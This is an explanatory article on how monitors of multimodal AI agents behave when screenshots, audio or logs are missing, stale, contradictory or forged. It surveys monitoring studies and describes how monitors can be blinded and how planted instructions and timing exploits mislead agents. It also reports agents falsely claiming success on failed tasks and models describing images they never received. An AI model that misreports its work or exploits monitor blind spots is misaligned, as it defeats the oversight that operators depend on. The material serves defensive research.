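# Monitoring multimodal AI agents when inputs are missing, degraded or faked

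## What does a monitor watch, and how can its inputs fail?

An AI agent is a program built around a language model. It works towards a goal in a loop: it takes in information about its surroundings, chooses an action, carries it out through other software and uses the result to choose the next one. A multimodal agent works with several types of information. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists language, images, records of a program's state and tool outputs among the possible inputs, and text, clicks and calls to other programs among the possible actions. Each stream of input is a channel, and its type is called a modality in research papers.

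Because an agent can act wrongly, its operator may add a monitor, a separate system that judges the agent's actions or progress and can warn someone, pass the decision to a person or block the action. The monitor often bases its verdicts on the same screenshots, recordings and logs that the agent uses. It has to respond even when those inputs are missing, blurred, out of date, contradictory or forged.

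Suppose a company runs an agent that pays supplier invoices on a desktop computer. The agent has three channels: screenshots of the accounting program, audio of phone calls with suppliers, and a text log of approved orders, the bank details on file and the agent's past actions. It is about to pay €4,800 to a paper supplier that recently asked for payment into a new bank account. Under company policy, the amount must match the approved order, and the supplier must have confirmed the new account by phone. A monitor checks both conditions before the click on "Pay" takes effect.

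### The harness, and the monitor's place in it

A language model cannot take a screenshot or press a button on its own. The ordinary software around it that does these things is called the harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) defines a harness by four parts: a loop that alternates reasoning, action and observation; tools for observing and changing the environment; management of what enters the model's context; and control mechanisms that work even if the model ignores its instructions. *When Agents Fail* (2026) instead divides the harness by function into six interfaces, which range from converting raw feedback into observations to enforcing permissions and budgets.

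Inputs pass through the harness before any model receives them. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) says the harness "decides which observations reach the model". So a screenshot can fail at the screen or afterwards, if the harness crops it, compresses it or drops it to save space. Desktop agents have a further weak point because they receive a picture and return coordinates for a click. This works with any application but, as *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) points out, it separates the observation from the click.

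A monitor can sit at different places in the agent's loop. If it works before an action, it holds the action back while it decides whether to allow it. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that suspends the agent's tool call, projects the state that would follow, checks that state against a policy, and then either allows the call or discards it and returns feedback to the agent. *Agents as Software* (2026) gives an example close to the invoice case, in which the monitor blocks an agent from issuing a refund because the customer has not yet shipped the goods back.

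During a run, a monitor can observe an agent without pausing each action for review. The monitor in *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) reads a desktop agent's screenshots, reasoning text, actions and timings, and raises an alarm while the agent is still working. After the run, an auditor has only the record, which can help recover a wrong payment but cannot prevent one. The auditing engine in *A^2E* (2026) stores when each activity began and ended, whether it succeeded and which larger activity it belonged to, so that an auditor can reconstruct what happened.

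In *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, Ferrando (2026) distinguishes connections that hold an operation from those that only report it, and notes that a monitor may receive a message labelled "before" and still be unable to stop the operation. His proof that a monitor prevents bad effects also requires every effect to pass through the checkpoint, so it does not cover a payment sent by another route.

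The consequences of an input failure depend on where the monitor sits in the process. An auditor can wait for a lost recording to be found, but a monitor holding a payment has to decide whether to release it, or pass the decision on, while the supplier waits.

### The agent's inputs and the monitor's inputs

An agent and its monitor may receive different inputs, so a failure can affect one and not the other. In Ferrando's design, each monitor gets its own selection of the events in a run, with some fields removed, and may also get records that the agent never receives.

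If only the agent loses its screenshots, it may click in the wrong place or enter an account number from an earlier invoice, but the monitor can still see the screen and catch the error. If only the monitor loses them, the agent works as well as before and the payment is probably fine, but it hasn't been checked. If a shared screen-capture service breaks, both lose their screenshots at once, so the agent makes more mistakes just when the monitor is least able to find them. This last case looks like the most dangerous, although that is an inference from the set-up and not a measured result.

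Ferrando also gives an exact condition for when a monitor's view is good enough. Let τ and τ′ be two possible histories of a run, obs(τ) what the monitor receives of a history, and b(τ) the correct answer to the question it must decide. The view is sufficient if, for every such pair,

obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′).

This condition means that histories that look the same to the monitor must deserve the same verdict. Removing the audio in the invoice case breaks this condition. A history in which the supplier confirmed the new account and one in which the supplier denied it now look identical, so no monitor with only the remaining inputs can judge both correctly. Refusing every such payment is safe, but it also blocks legitimate ones and, as Ferrando notes, does not restore the lost distinction.

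### Five ways for an input to fail

A *missing* input is a channel that delivers nothing. *MissMAC-Bench* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a test of models that recognise emotion and sentiment in video, lists sensor failure and interference from the environment as causes, and distinguishes fixed patterns of loss, where the same channel is always absent, from random ones. Both could occur in the payments office, where one supplier might never phone and the recorder might drop out on some days. The monitor should first check whether its verdict depends on the lost channel. It doesn't need the audio for a payment into the account already on file, but no other input can replace the recording for a payment into the new account, so the monitor must obtain it or hold the payment.

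A monitor can respond to a missing input only if it has a sign that the input is missing. This is usually a presence mask, a record with one bit per channel. Moayedikia (2026), in *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities*, writes it as s ∈ {0,1}^M for M channels, where 1 means that the channel is physically available. If the channels are screenshots, audio and log, in that order, a payment step without audio has the mask (1, 0, 1). *ARMOR* (2026) uses the same kind of mask to diagnose faults in large software systems, with 1 for data that the system collected successfully. Software often fills gaps with zeros, which may look like a real reading to a model, so the monitor needs the mask to tell a silent phone line from a recording that never arrived.

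A *degraded* input still arrives, but with less information than usual. *Modality Fault Lines* (Kang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on models that answer questions from text, pictures and sound (ordinary models, not monitors). Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 84.2% of 273 questions correctly with clean inputs, 73.6% with heavy noise on the pictures and 71.0% with no pictures at all. Having the noisy pictures rather than none therefore gained it only about seven questions. With heavily reduced resolution, the same model still scored 85.1%, so the kind of damage matters as well as its severity. In the payment step, compression might leave the amount readable but smear the last digits of the account number. The monitor can then accept the amount and request a new or closer screenshot to read the account number.

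An input is *stale* when the channel delivers an accurate record of an earlier moment as if it were current. The picture itself may be perfectly sharp. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) defines staleness precisely for actions. Let v(a, s) be 1 if action a is valid on screen s, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent picks a from screenshot o, but the click lands on the later screen s′. The action is stale when v(a, o) > v(a, s′), meaning that it was valid on the screenshot but is not valid on the later screen. A screenshot can also come too early, before the previous action has finished changing the page.

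Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, show that an agent can fail because it acts on an old observation, not only because it is slow. In one of their tasks, an agent had to click on a moving balloon. At the higher speeds, aiming at the latest observed position instead of the original one raised success from 0% to 100%, with no change in response time. They use "stale" only for cases where newer evidence was available before the agent committed to its action. If the screen changes after the agent commits, a new observation comes too late, and only faster delivery of the action helps.

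In the invoice example, suppose the list reloads while the agent is reasoning, and the "Pay" button in the old position now belongs to a different supplier. Enhancing the old screenshot would not help. The monitor needs to know when the harness took that screenshot, and it needs a new one immediately before the payment goes out. The monitor's own checks add to the delay, so a slow monitor can make this problem worse. Ferrando's system has a related safeguard. After a gap in event delivery, it marks the affected monitor "desynchronised" instead of silently continuing with old information.

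Inputs are *contradictory* when channels disagree with each other. Suppose the screenshot shows €8,400 and the log shows €4,800, and both are legible and current. At least one must be wrong about the amount due, but the disagreement alone doesn't reveal which. Averaging them doesn't help, because the result, €6,600, matches neither source. The payment should wait until another source, such as the original order, settles the amount. Sometimes the inputs don't support any answer. The *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) creates conflicts by swapping channels between unrelated scenes, and human annotators favoured declining to answer in about 98% of cases where all three channels were swapped.

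Finally, a *spoofed* input has content that someone has falsified to mislead. For example, a fraudster imitates the supplier's voice on the phone and confirms the new account. The audio is present, clear and recent, and it agrees with the forged invoice on the screen. Replaying the audio or fetching a second copy only repeats the false content. The monitor needs evidence through a channel the fraudster does not control, such as a call to the number already on file, and someone should treat the incident as an attack.

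These categories overlap. An out-of-date screenshot may contradict the log, and an attacker can make a screenshot out of date on purpose. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes how an attacker can use the seconds between a browser agent's look at a page and its click to change what the click will do. The same delay is harmless if the page doesn't change. The monitor may have to respond before anyone knows the cause.

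The presence mask is (1, 1, 1) in four of the five versions of the payment step, because it records whether each input arrived, not whether its content is true. *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence* (2026) makes the same distinction with medical data, where a missing channel contributes nothing to the prediction but a corrupted one still counts as observed and may mislead. One of its tests progressively replaces patients' laboratory values with random numbers, and a presence mask would mark the laboratory channel as present throughout.

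### Terms for the monitor's verdict

A monitor is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a calibrated monitor gives many payments a 90% chance of being correct, about nine in ten of them are. Moayedikia argues that a model which loses a channel and keeps its confidence unchanged is miscalibrated by definition, because it has less information than before. This holds if the channel was relevant to the question, but it seems a little too strong as a general claim. Losing an irrelevant channel shouldn't change the model's confidence. For example, the audio is irrelevant when a supplier's account hasn't changed.

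Abstention means declining to give a verdict because the evidence is inconclusive. Someone or something still has to decide what happens to the pending payment.

A false alarm occurs when the monitor flags an acceptable action, and the false alarm rate is the share of acceptable actions or runs that it flags. A missed detection is a bad action that the monitor doesn't flag. Stricter thresholds usually reduce one of these errors and increase the other. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) replayed recorded agent runs through a simple monitor and found a setting that raised no false alarms but caught only 11.3% of failures. Another setting caught 85.2%, but about one in seven of its alarms was false. A guarantee may cover only one kind of error. The monitor of Kumar and colleagues, for example, limits only false alarms. Input failures can cause either error. A noisy screenshot may look suspicious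 and set off a false alarm, or it may hide a wrong digit and lead to a missed detection.

When a monitor cannot evaluate an action, a fail-open system lets the action proceed and a fail-closed system blocks it, provided the monitor is placed where it can block actions. If the call-recording service is down for an afternoon, a fail-open system pays every supplier with a new account, including any fraudsters, while a fail-closed system pays none of them. The better choice depends on how much a wrong payment would cost compared with a late one.

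### Which channels agents use in practice

Most agents in commercial use are less multimodal than the one in the payments office. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners between April and November 2025. Their main analysis covers 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of the 29 systems with reported input types, 93% accepted text. Support for other inputs was limited, but the largest planned growth was in images, video, scientific data and data about places and times. Teams said in interviews that they begin with text because it is easier to measure, validate and debug.

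The survey also found that in 68% of the systems the agent takes at most ten steps before a person steps in, and that 66% tolerate response times of minutes or longer. That is enough time for a monitor to retake a screenshot, and often enough to look for a recording. The sample is small, leans towards the researchers' own professional networks and is now about a year old, so the overall pattern is more useful than the exact percentages. The survey asked about the inputs of agents but not about those of the monitors that watch them.

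## Which inputs do today's monitors rely on?

The evidence on monitors' inputs comes from individual systems. Some follow an agent's behaviour over a whole run, some judge a single action from a screenshot, some read only text, and some classify content without considering actions. A few of the studies below removed text or past screenshots from a monitor's input. No experiment described here cut off a monitor's current screenshot or audio during a run, so the effects of such a loss can only be inferred.

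### How CURA turns behaviour into an alarm

CURA, the monitor that Kumar and colleagues built for desktop agents, contains no language model. At each step it collects the screenshot, the agent's reasoning text, the action and four measurements: how much the screen changed, how long the step took, how many tokens (word fragments) the agent wrote and how long its reasoning was. From these it computes six signals:

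- *Change-of-plan phrases*: the share of the last ten steps in which the reasoning contains a phrase such as "not working" or "going in circles", from a fixed list of sixteen patterns.
- *Output tokens*: how much the agent wrote at this step.
- *Unusual readings*: how far the four measurements lie from their usual values for the same type of action in successful runs.
- *Visual surprise*: how much the next screenshot differs from the one that a simple model, fitted to successful runs, predicts.
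- *Screen entropy*: how evenly the steps so far are spread over different screens.
- *Screen novelty*: how much recent screens differ from earlier ones, with the newest screen weighted most.

CURA puts the signals on a common scale and adds them up. If s_{j,t} is signal j at step t, and μ_j and σ_j are its average and standard deviation in successful runs, the step score is

S_t = Σ_j sign_j · (s_{j,t} − μ_j) / σ_j.

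Each sign is +1 or −1, chosen in advance so that a higher score means more risk. Novelty gets −1, because a run that stops reaching new screens is suspicious. One odd step proves little, so CURA keeps a running sum:

W_0 = 0, W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + S_t − k), with k = 0.5.

The monitor raises an alarm when the running sum W_t reaches a threshold θ. For example, with k = 0.5, step scores of 2.0, 1.5 and −1.0 give sums of 1.5, 2.5 and 1.0. Subtracting k at each step lets the sum fall during ordinary steps. The floor at zero prevents a long calm stretch from pushing the sum so low that it hides later trouble.

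Kumar and colleagues used only successful runs to set the alarm threshold, θ. They split the runs into two groups, fitted the models and constants on one, and used the other to choose θ. Starting with the highest candidate, they counted how many runs in that second group would have set off the alarm. They then used an exact binomial test to check whether a count that low would be unlikely if the true false alarm rate were above the target α. If so, they moved to the next lower threshold, and they kept the last one that passed. With at least 95% confidence, the false alarm rate at that threshold is no higher than α.

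With this method, an operator needs at least 29 successful runs to certify a 10% limit on the false alarm rate, and more if any of them triggers an alarm. If the true rate were 10%, the chance of seeing no alarm in 29 successful runs would be 0.9^29, or 4.7%. With 28 runs it would be 5.2%, which is too high to pass.

### The test on 361 desktop tasks

Kumar and colleagues tested CURA on an agent that used the model Qwen3.7-plus to carry out 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of work in ordinary desktop programs. The agent fully solved 290 tasks and failed 71. It ended 64 of the 71 failures by claiming success, and it never declared failure. The agent's closing message is therefore nearly always available to a monitor, but it is weak evidence of whether the work is right.

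With a target false alarm rate of 10%, the threshold was 16.97. CURA flagged 30 of the 71 failures (42.3%), typically 31 steps before the run ended, and 19 of the 290 successes, a false alarm rate of 6.6%. When the researchers repeated the test 200 times with a third group of successes held back for measuring false alarms, CURA caught 41% of failures on average, with a false alarm rate of 5.6%. An alarm based only on the number of tokens, calibrated in the same way, caught 34% of failures.

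CURA works best when an agent struggles for a long time. It caught 17 of 28 failures in tasks involving several programs, but only two of nine in the browser and none of the five in the word processor and media player. The failures it missed were mostly short, smooth runs that ended in a confident false claim.

An agent could easily make a wrong payment without hesitation by opening the right program, copying the account number from a forged invoice and clicking "Pay". CURA also shrinks each screenshot to a width of 224 pixels before analysing it, so it can follow the agent's progress through changes on the screen but is unlikely to notice a wrong digit in the payment details.

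### How much the screenshots add

Kumar and colleagues also measured how well a risk score separates failed from successful runs after the fact. They added groups of signals one at a time, which is the closest their work comes to a channel-loss test. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

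| Signals in the risk score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Run length and token count | 0.794 |
| Plus phrases in the reasoning, repeated actions and use of the Escape key | 0.797 |
| Plus unusual readings, including timing | 0.803 |
| Plus visual surprise | 0.828 |
| Token count alone | 0.802 |

Visual surprise is the only addition with a statistically significant effect (p = 0.043). The 71 failures and 290 successes form 20,590 failure-success pairs, and the gain of 0.025 means the score orders about 510 more of them correctly. But the full set of signals does not significantly beat the token count alone (p = 0.101). In a stricter analysis, which refitted the models and reselected the signals for each part of the data, the full set also scored 0.802.

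The benefit depends on the agent too. When the researchers refitted the score for a much weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, adding visual surprise lowered the AUROC from 0.784 with length alone to 0.768. That agent had solved only 113 tasks, which left fewer examples of normal behaviour to learn from.

The table doesn't quite show what happens without screenshots, because even the 0.803 score uses the "unusual readings", which include the amount of screen change. A version with no visual information would probably score near 0.80. More importantly, the researchers fitted new weights for each row, so the figures show how well a monitor *designed* without visual surprise can rank finished runs. A monitor that loses its screenshots halfway through a run still uses weights and a threshold that were set with screenshots available.

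### Why a lost or frozen screen voids the guarantee

CURA's guarantee applies to successful runs that resemble the ones used to set the threshold, all of which had working screenshots. Surprise, entropy and novelty depend entirely on screenshots, and the unusual-readings signal depends on them in part. Only the phrases and the token count don't depend on them. Without screenshots, the sum W_t follows a different distribution, so the threshold of 16.97 no longer has a known false alarm rate.

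The actual rate could rise or fall. If the software sets the missing signals to their averages, they add nothing to the score, and the alarm will probably go off less often for both good and bad runs. If it substitutes a blank image, the first blank may register as a large surprise and the following ones as a screen that never changes. Kumar and colleagues did not test either case, but they showed that the threshold is fragile. The false alarm rate tripled when a stronger model took over the planning, even though every input still worked.

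A frozen screen is harder to spot than a missing one, because a picture still arrives at every step. Suppose the monitor's copy freezes while the agent sees the real screen and works normally. The effects below are inferred from the signals' definitions, not measured.

| Signal | Effect of the frozen copy | Effect on the step score |
|---|---|---|
| Change-of-plan phrases | None | None |
| Output tokens | None | None |
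| Unusual readings | Screen change drops to zero, which is odd after most clicks | Up |
| Visual surprise | The next image equals the current one, which is probably close to the prediction | Probably down |
| Screen entropy | Every new step counts as a visit to the same screen | Down, if high entropy counts as risky |
| Screen novelty | Falls by 30% per step, to under 3% of its starting value after ten steps | Up |

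The entropy can fall quickly. After ten steps on ten different screens, it is ln 10, or 2.30. If the picture then freezes for twenty steps, the entropy drops to 1.27.

The signals move in opposite directions, so the net effect depends on constants that would have to come from real runs. If the freeze added 1.5 to the score at each step of an otherwise average run, W_t would grow by 1.0 per step and set off a false alarm at the seventeenth step. If it added only 0.4, W_t would stay near zero and set off no alarm. A freeze that lowered the score could hide a failing run.

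If the agent also receives the frozen picture, its behaviour will change. It may repeat clicks, write more and note that the page "still shows" the old content, which is one of CURA's sixteen patterns. The alarm would then probably go off, correctly, but it wouldn't identify the broken screen feed as the cause. Identifying the cause requires a separate check for stale screenshots.

Losing the reasoning text carries a different risk, because the monitor would then find no change-of-plan phrases, just as it would with a confident agent. The reasoning length would fall to zero, which might count as unusual, but the net effect is again unknown.

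An operator could prepare for some of these cases by replaying old successful runs with the screenshots removed or frozen, then setting a separate threshold for each condition. CURA works from records that the harness already keeps, so these runs can be replayed. Each threshold would need at least 29 successful runs, but the same runs could be reused for every condition. These thresholds would cover faults that affect only the monitor. When the agent loses the screen too, it behaves differently, so recordings of normal runs are no longer a fair sample. Even with a separate threshold, CURA returns only an alarm or no alarm, unlike methods that return a prediction set and can widen it when there is little evidence.

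### DeAction judges each action from the screen

Monitors built on language models can examine the details that CURA ignores. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes DeAction, which checks each action a desktop agent proposes before the agent can take it. DeAction reads the user's task, the proposed action, the current screenshot and a short text summary of the earlier steps. It does not need the agent's reasoning.

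A quick first check lets through actions that clearly serve the task. For each remaining action, a language model searches the screen for planted instructions, works out what the action does, predicts its result and compares that result with the user's goal. If the model flags the action, the agent receives the explanation and can propose another.

Ning and colleagues tested DeAction on 2,264 actions that human annotators had labelled. The annotators judged 1,000 of them misaligned because they followed planted instructions, caused harm or were unrelated to the task. With GPT-5.1 Thinking, DeAction flagged 76.8% of the misaligned actions, and 89.9% of its flags were correct. These figures imply that it also wrongly flagged about 7% of the other actions.

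That rate is per action, whereas CURA's is per run. If errors were independent, a run of twenty acceptable actions would contain at least one false alarm about three times in four. However, each false alarm from DeAction disrupts the run less, because it triggers a revision instead of ending the run.

In live tests on 50 tasks with planted instructions, DeAction cut the attackers' success rate from 60% to 6% for an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and by similar proportions for two others. Success on ordinary OSWorld tasks changed little for two of the three agents and rose from 26.0% to 30.7% for the third. DeAction's checks took 7.2 of the 28.1 seconds in an average step, during which the screen could change between the screenshot and the click.

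The researchers also tested DeAction with three kinds of history. On a sample of 566 actions, it performed worst with only a list of earlier actions, better with the earlier screenshots added, and best with text summaries in place of those screenshots. So a monitor can do without old screenshots if their important facts have already been extracted. But DeAction had the current screenshot in all three conditions, and the summaries themselves come from screenshots taken before and after each action. One bad screenshot could therefore leave a false statement in the history even after the feed recovers (this is also an inference).

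The current screenshot seems much harder to replace. A desktop agent's action may be just a click at position (339, 76). In one error that Ning and colleagues analysed, DeAction had a clear screenshot but thought this click would open the "Window" menu instead of the "Slide" menu, and wrongly flagged it. Without a screenshot or any other record of the page's layout, a monitor can't tell from the coordinates what the agent is about to press, so in the invoice case it could not tell that the next click was "Pay".

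### Monitors that read commands and reasoning

A terminal command is easier to interpret on its own than a click. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested monitors that received no screenshots. The researchers gave nine agents 52 malicious tasks from their CUAHarm benchmark, such as disabling a firewall or adding a hidden user with full privileges. The agents worked through a text terminal. A language model read each command along with the task instruction and the agent's reasoning, and one flag at any step counted as a detection.

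The average detection rate across nine agents and four monitor models was 77%. The paper calls this accuracy, but every task was malicious, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%, and the experiment gives no false alarm rate. The monitor models, GPT-4o and three versions of Claude Sonnet, are now well behind the best available.

In a second condition, the monitors read only the commands, without the agent's reasoning or the task instruction. The average of the published results fell from 76.9% to 65.1%, but because both inputs were removed together, the test doesn't show how much each one mattered. For example, one agent copied a user's pictures to an upload folder, which looks harmless as a command. The reasoning text revealed that the task was to do it "stealthily", and only the monitor that read this text flagged it.

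The true effect may be smaller than twelve points. The condition without reasoning leaves out tasks that an agent refused immediately, since there were no commands to judge, so the two averages cover different sets of tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 refused at most one task each, so their averages cover nearly the same tasks in both conditions, and their average detection fell only from 74.2% to 71.7%. For GPT-5, which refused 29 of the 52 tasks, detection fell from 73% to 55%. Part of the overall drop probably comes from the change in tasks, although GPT-5's reasoning may also have been more revealing.

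For Mistral Large 2, all four monitors did slightly better without the extra text. Tian and colleagues describe a case in which an agent overloaded a computer's processor and shut the machine down. The monitor mistook this for a routine stress test when it was given the agent's reasoning, but recognised the harm when it saw only the commands. Extra input can mislead a monitor as well as help it, particularly when the suspected agent writes that input.

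### Monitors that search long text records

Work on software often leaves a long record, and the monitor's problem is then to find the relevant part. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built AgentMonBench to test whether monitors can find decisions that a user should check and point to the evidence for them. The monitors read only text: program code, task documents, messages and records of tool calls. There are 100 cases in each of three parts:

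- In *SpecGAP*, the researchers deleted requirements from the task document, and the monitor must find behaviour in the code that the document no longer explains.
- In *SilentSwap*, they changed the behaviour of the code in ways that its existing tests don't catch.
- In *FeedbackTrace*, the record is a real conversation that stops just before the user objects to something, and the monitor must identify the questionable decision.

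Sun and colleagues compared the raw record with a version that a fixed program had reorganised. The program groups related pieces of evidence, links the groups and keeps a reference to each source. The reorganised version usually helped, although it contained no new information. On SilentSwap, the score for locating the changed code, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.560 to 0.708 for the model GLM-5.3 and from 0.555 to 0.681 for Kimi K3.

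A monitor can miss the evidence it needs even when its input is complete and undamaged. In FeedbackTrace, length made evidence harder to find in the raw conversations. Three models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 66.7% of the shortest third of cases, but in only 42.2% of the longest third. Longer cases may also be harder for other reasons.

False alarms were a serious problem. In a separate test with 50 cases that needed the user's attention and 50 that didn't, the false alarm rate ranged from 12% to 88%, depending on the model, the task and the form of the input. GPT-5.6 Luna had the 88% rate on raw conversations, where it caught 90% of the cases that needed attention by flagging nearly everything. The CUAHarm detection rates are hard to judge without a matching false alarm rate for the same reason.

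SpecGAP resembles an input-loss test because part of the monitor's evidence is missing and the monitor can compare what remains with the code. On the raw files, the eight models scored between 0.123 and 0.494 for identifying the missing requirements. Their instructions told them that some requirements might be missing, so the test measures how well a monitor can reconstruct a gap it has been warned about. It doesn't show whether the monitor would suspect a gap without that warning.

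In a smaller demonstration, a coding agent's tests of its connection to an online service passed, but they had used saved responses and never contacted the service. When the agent reviewed the reorganised evidence, it found only a reused response and reported that the live connection remained unverified. There was only one run with the review and one without, so the demonstration illustrates the idea but doesn't provide a success rate. Checking where a record came from would also suit the payments office, where a log entry reading "account confirmed" may be based on last year's phone call.

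### Classifiers for text, images, video and audio

The monitors above work with screens and text. *OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents OmniGuard, a guardrail, or model that checks content against a safety policy. OmniGuard also accepts video and audio, alone or combined with other inputs. It labels content safe or unsafe, lists the categories of any violation and gives a written explanation. The researchers trained versions with 3 and 7 billion parameters on more than 210,000 examples, with explanations written by larger models, and evaluated them on 15 benchmarks.

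GuardReasoner-Omni (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers the same four types of input. It writes out its reasoning before judging both a user's request and a model's response. Zhu, Liu and colleagues trained it on 181,000 examples, then trained it further on those where its answers were inconsistent.

The main measure for GuardReasoner-Omni is F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful items that the model flags. On 24 benchmarks of harmful requests, the larger version averaged 82.0% for text, 92.4% for images, 81.2% for video and 86.0% for audio, but its scores on individual audio benchmarks ranged from 45.4% to 100%. An operator therefore can't assume from a high audio average that a monitor is good at judging phone calls.

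The main evaluations of OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni do not compare verdicts on the same example before and after an input channel is removed or corrupted. OmniGuard tests whether safety knowledge carries over to input types absent from training, which is a different problem from losing an input during use. GuardReasoner-Omni's benchmarks include both single and paired inputs, but these come from different datasets, so the difference in scores doesn't show what the second input contributed.

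In an example from the OmniGuard paper, the text "I want to fly" and a picture of a person on a rooftop are each harmless, but together they may indicate a suicide risk. Without the picture, the text is the same as that of someone planning a holiday. The text alone therefore fails Ferrando's condition, and better training cannot make up for the missing picture.

Converting one channel into another can cause a similar but milder loss. The GuardReasoner-Omni paper notes that systems that transcribe speech before checking it discard tone, urgency and background sounds. A transcript of the supplier's call might include "yes, that's our new account" but omit the second voice telling the speaker what to say.

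Neither classifier would be enough to monitor the payments office, even with every channel working. A forged invoice contains nothing violent, hateful or otherwise objectionable, and whether the payment is acceptable depends on the approved order and the account on file. But the models do accept the right kinds of input, and the paired benchmarks would make it easy to test the effect of removing an input. The test would delete one half of each pair, run the classifier again, and count how often it returns "safe" when the deleted half was what made the example unsafe.

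## Does a model notice when an input is missing?

Researchers have run deletion tests like this on general-purpose models, though not on monitors. They ask about a picture or sound without supplying it and record whether the model says it is missing. In most of these tests, the models usually answered anyway. A monitor built on such a model might approve a payment because of a screenshot it never received.

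### Questions about images that nobody attached

In the most detailed study, *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) at Stanford wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, number plates and handwritten notes. They sent each question as text only, with no system prompt and no hint that an image was missing. One question was "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" If a question also made sense without a picture, such as one about the phase of the moon, they added "Answer based on the image."

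The models were GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all among the leading models of late 2025. GPT-5 also judged whether each response mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of responses that did neither. On average, the models confidently described the absent image more than 60% of the time. The University of Virginia's *mirage lesson plan* lists rates of 90.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 86% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 81% for GPT-5.1.

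The answers were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported the number plate "BYR 3342" and a crowd of 98 people. GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle when asked about the same non-existent tissue slide. Each answer looks normal by itself, and the problem is visible only when the two are compared.

Small changes to the prompt made the problem worse. When the researchers told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, most mirage rates rose to between 90% and 100%. Adding a false line that read "Number of attachments: 1" also raised the rates sharply. The companies' chat applications detected missing images more often than the same models did through an API, the interface that other software uses. The false line removed most of that advantage.

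A monitor would normally run through an API, with a fixed prompt that mentions a screenshot and asks for a judgment based on it. A monitor built on a model of that generation would therefore probably fail to notice a missing screenshot more than 60% of the time.

Invented content can also be biased toward one kind of answer. Asadi and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro that a medical image was attached when none was, and asked for a diagnosis. They did this 200 times for each of five kinds of image. The model diagnosed disease more often than it reported normal findings, and the diseases included heart attacks and skin cancer. A monitor asked to look for fraud might likewise invent signs of fraud, while one asked to confirm a payment might invent the confirmation. Nobody has tested this with monitors, but the first error would raise a false alarm and the second could let a fraudulent payment through.

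### How much of a benchmark score survives

Asadi and colleagues then removed the images from six established benchmarks and tested four models: GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. For each model and benchmark they calculated

mirage score = (accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images) × 100%.

On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks near the top of that range.

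Lucky guesses explain part of this. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of 430 yes/no questions about medical scans, so random guessing would get about half of them right. If a model scored 75% with the scans, random guessing would earn a mirage score of 67%. The prompts also required an answer, which pushed even a model that noticed the missing image to choose one. The mirage score is therefore better evidence about the benchmarks than about whether models notice missing images.

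The researchers showed how much the wording of questions can reveal by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-only model with about 3 billion parameters, to answer questions about chest X-rays it never saw. They trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large benchmark of chest X-ray questions. On a held-out test set, it beat all the leading multimodal models in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have seen the test questions in its original training.

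Accuracy is an equally weak sign that a monitor uses its inputs. If 95% of a company's payments are correct, a monitor that approves everything is right 95% of the time. Its accuracy would be the same if the screenshots had stopped arriving months ago, as long as the share of bad payments hadn't changed.

### Assuming an image, or guessing without one

In the tests so far, the prompt didn't mention that the image was missing. Asadi and colleagues compared this with a second condition, in which they told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. The model had no image in either condition, yet its accuracy was lower in most question categories when the prompt mentioned the removal. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions, it did better without the warning in 23 of 30 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two.

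The researchers suggest that the model works in two ways. When it answers as if an image were present, it constructs a plausible picture and draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark. When it treats its answer as a guess, it relies more cautiously on the text. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers call it a hypothesis and did not examine the model's internal workings. The extra instruction also asked the model to give its reasons, which may have affected the answers.

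For monitoring, the useful finding is that telling a model truthfully that an input is missing changes its behaviour. The lower accuracy matters less, because benchmark accuracy includes lucky guesses, and a monitor that correctly guesses what an unseen screen shows still hasn't checked the payment.

### B-Clean removes questions that need no image

If models can answer many of a benchmark's questions without the image, the benchmark needs some way to exclude those questions. Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, which first runs every model in the comparison without images, then deletes each question that any model answered correctly. An optional step trains a text-only model to find further questions with giveaway patterns. Finally, the models being compared answer the remaining questions with the images restored.

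The researchers applied B-Clean, without its optional step, to MMMU-Pro and two scientific benchmarks, MicroVQA (microscope images) and MedXpertQA-MM (medical cases). The "without images" column below is calculated from their published counts of correct answers.

| Benchmark and questions kept | Model | Without images | With images | With images, after B-Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
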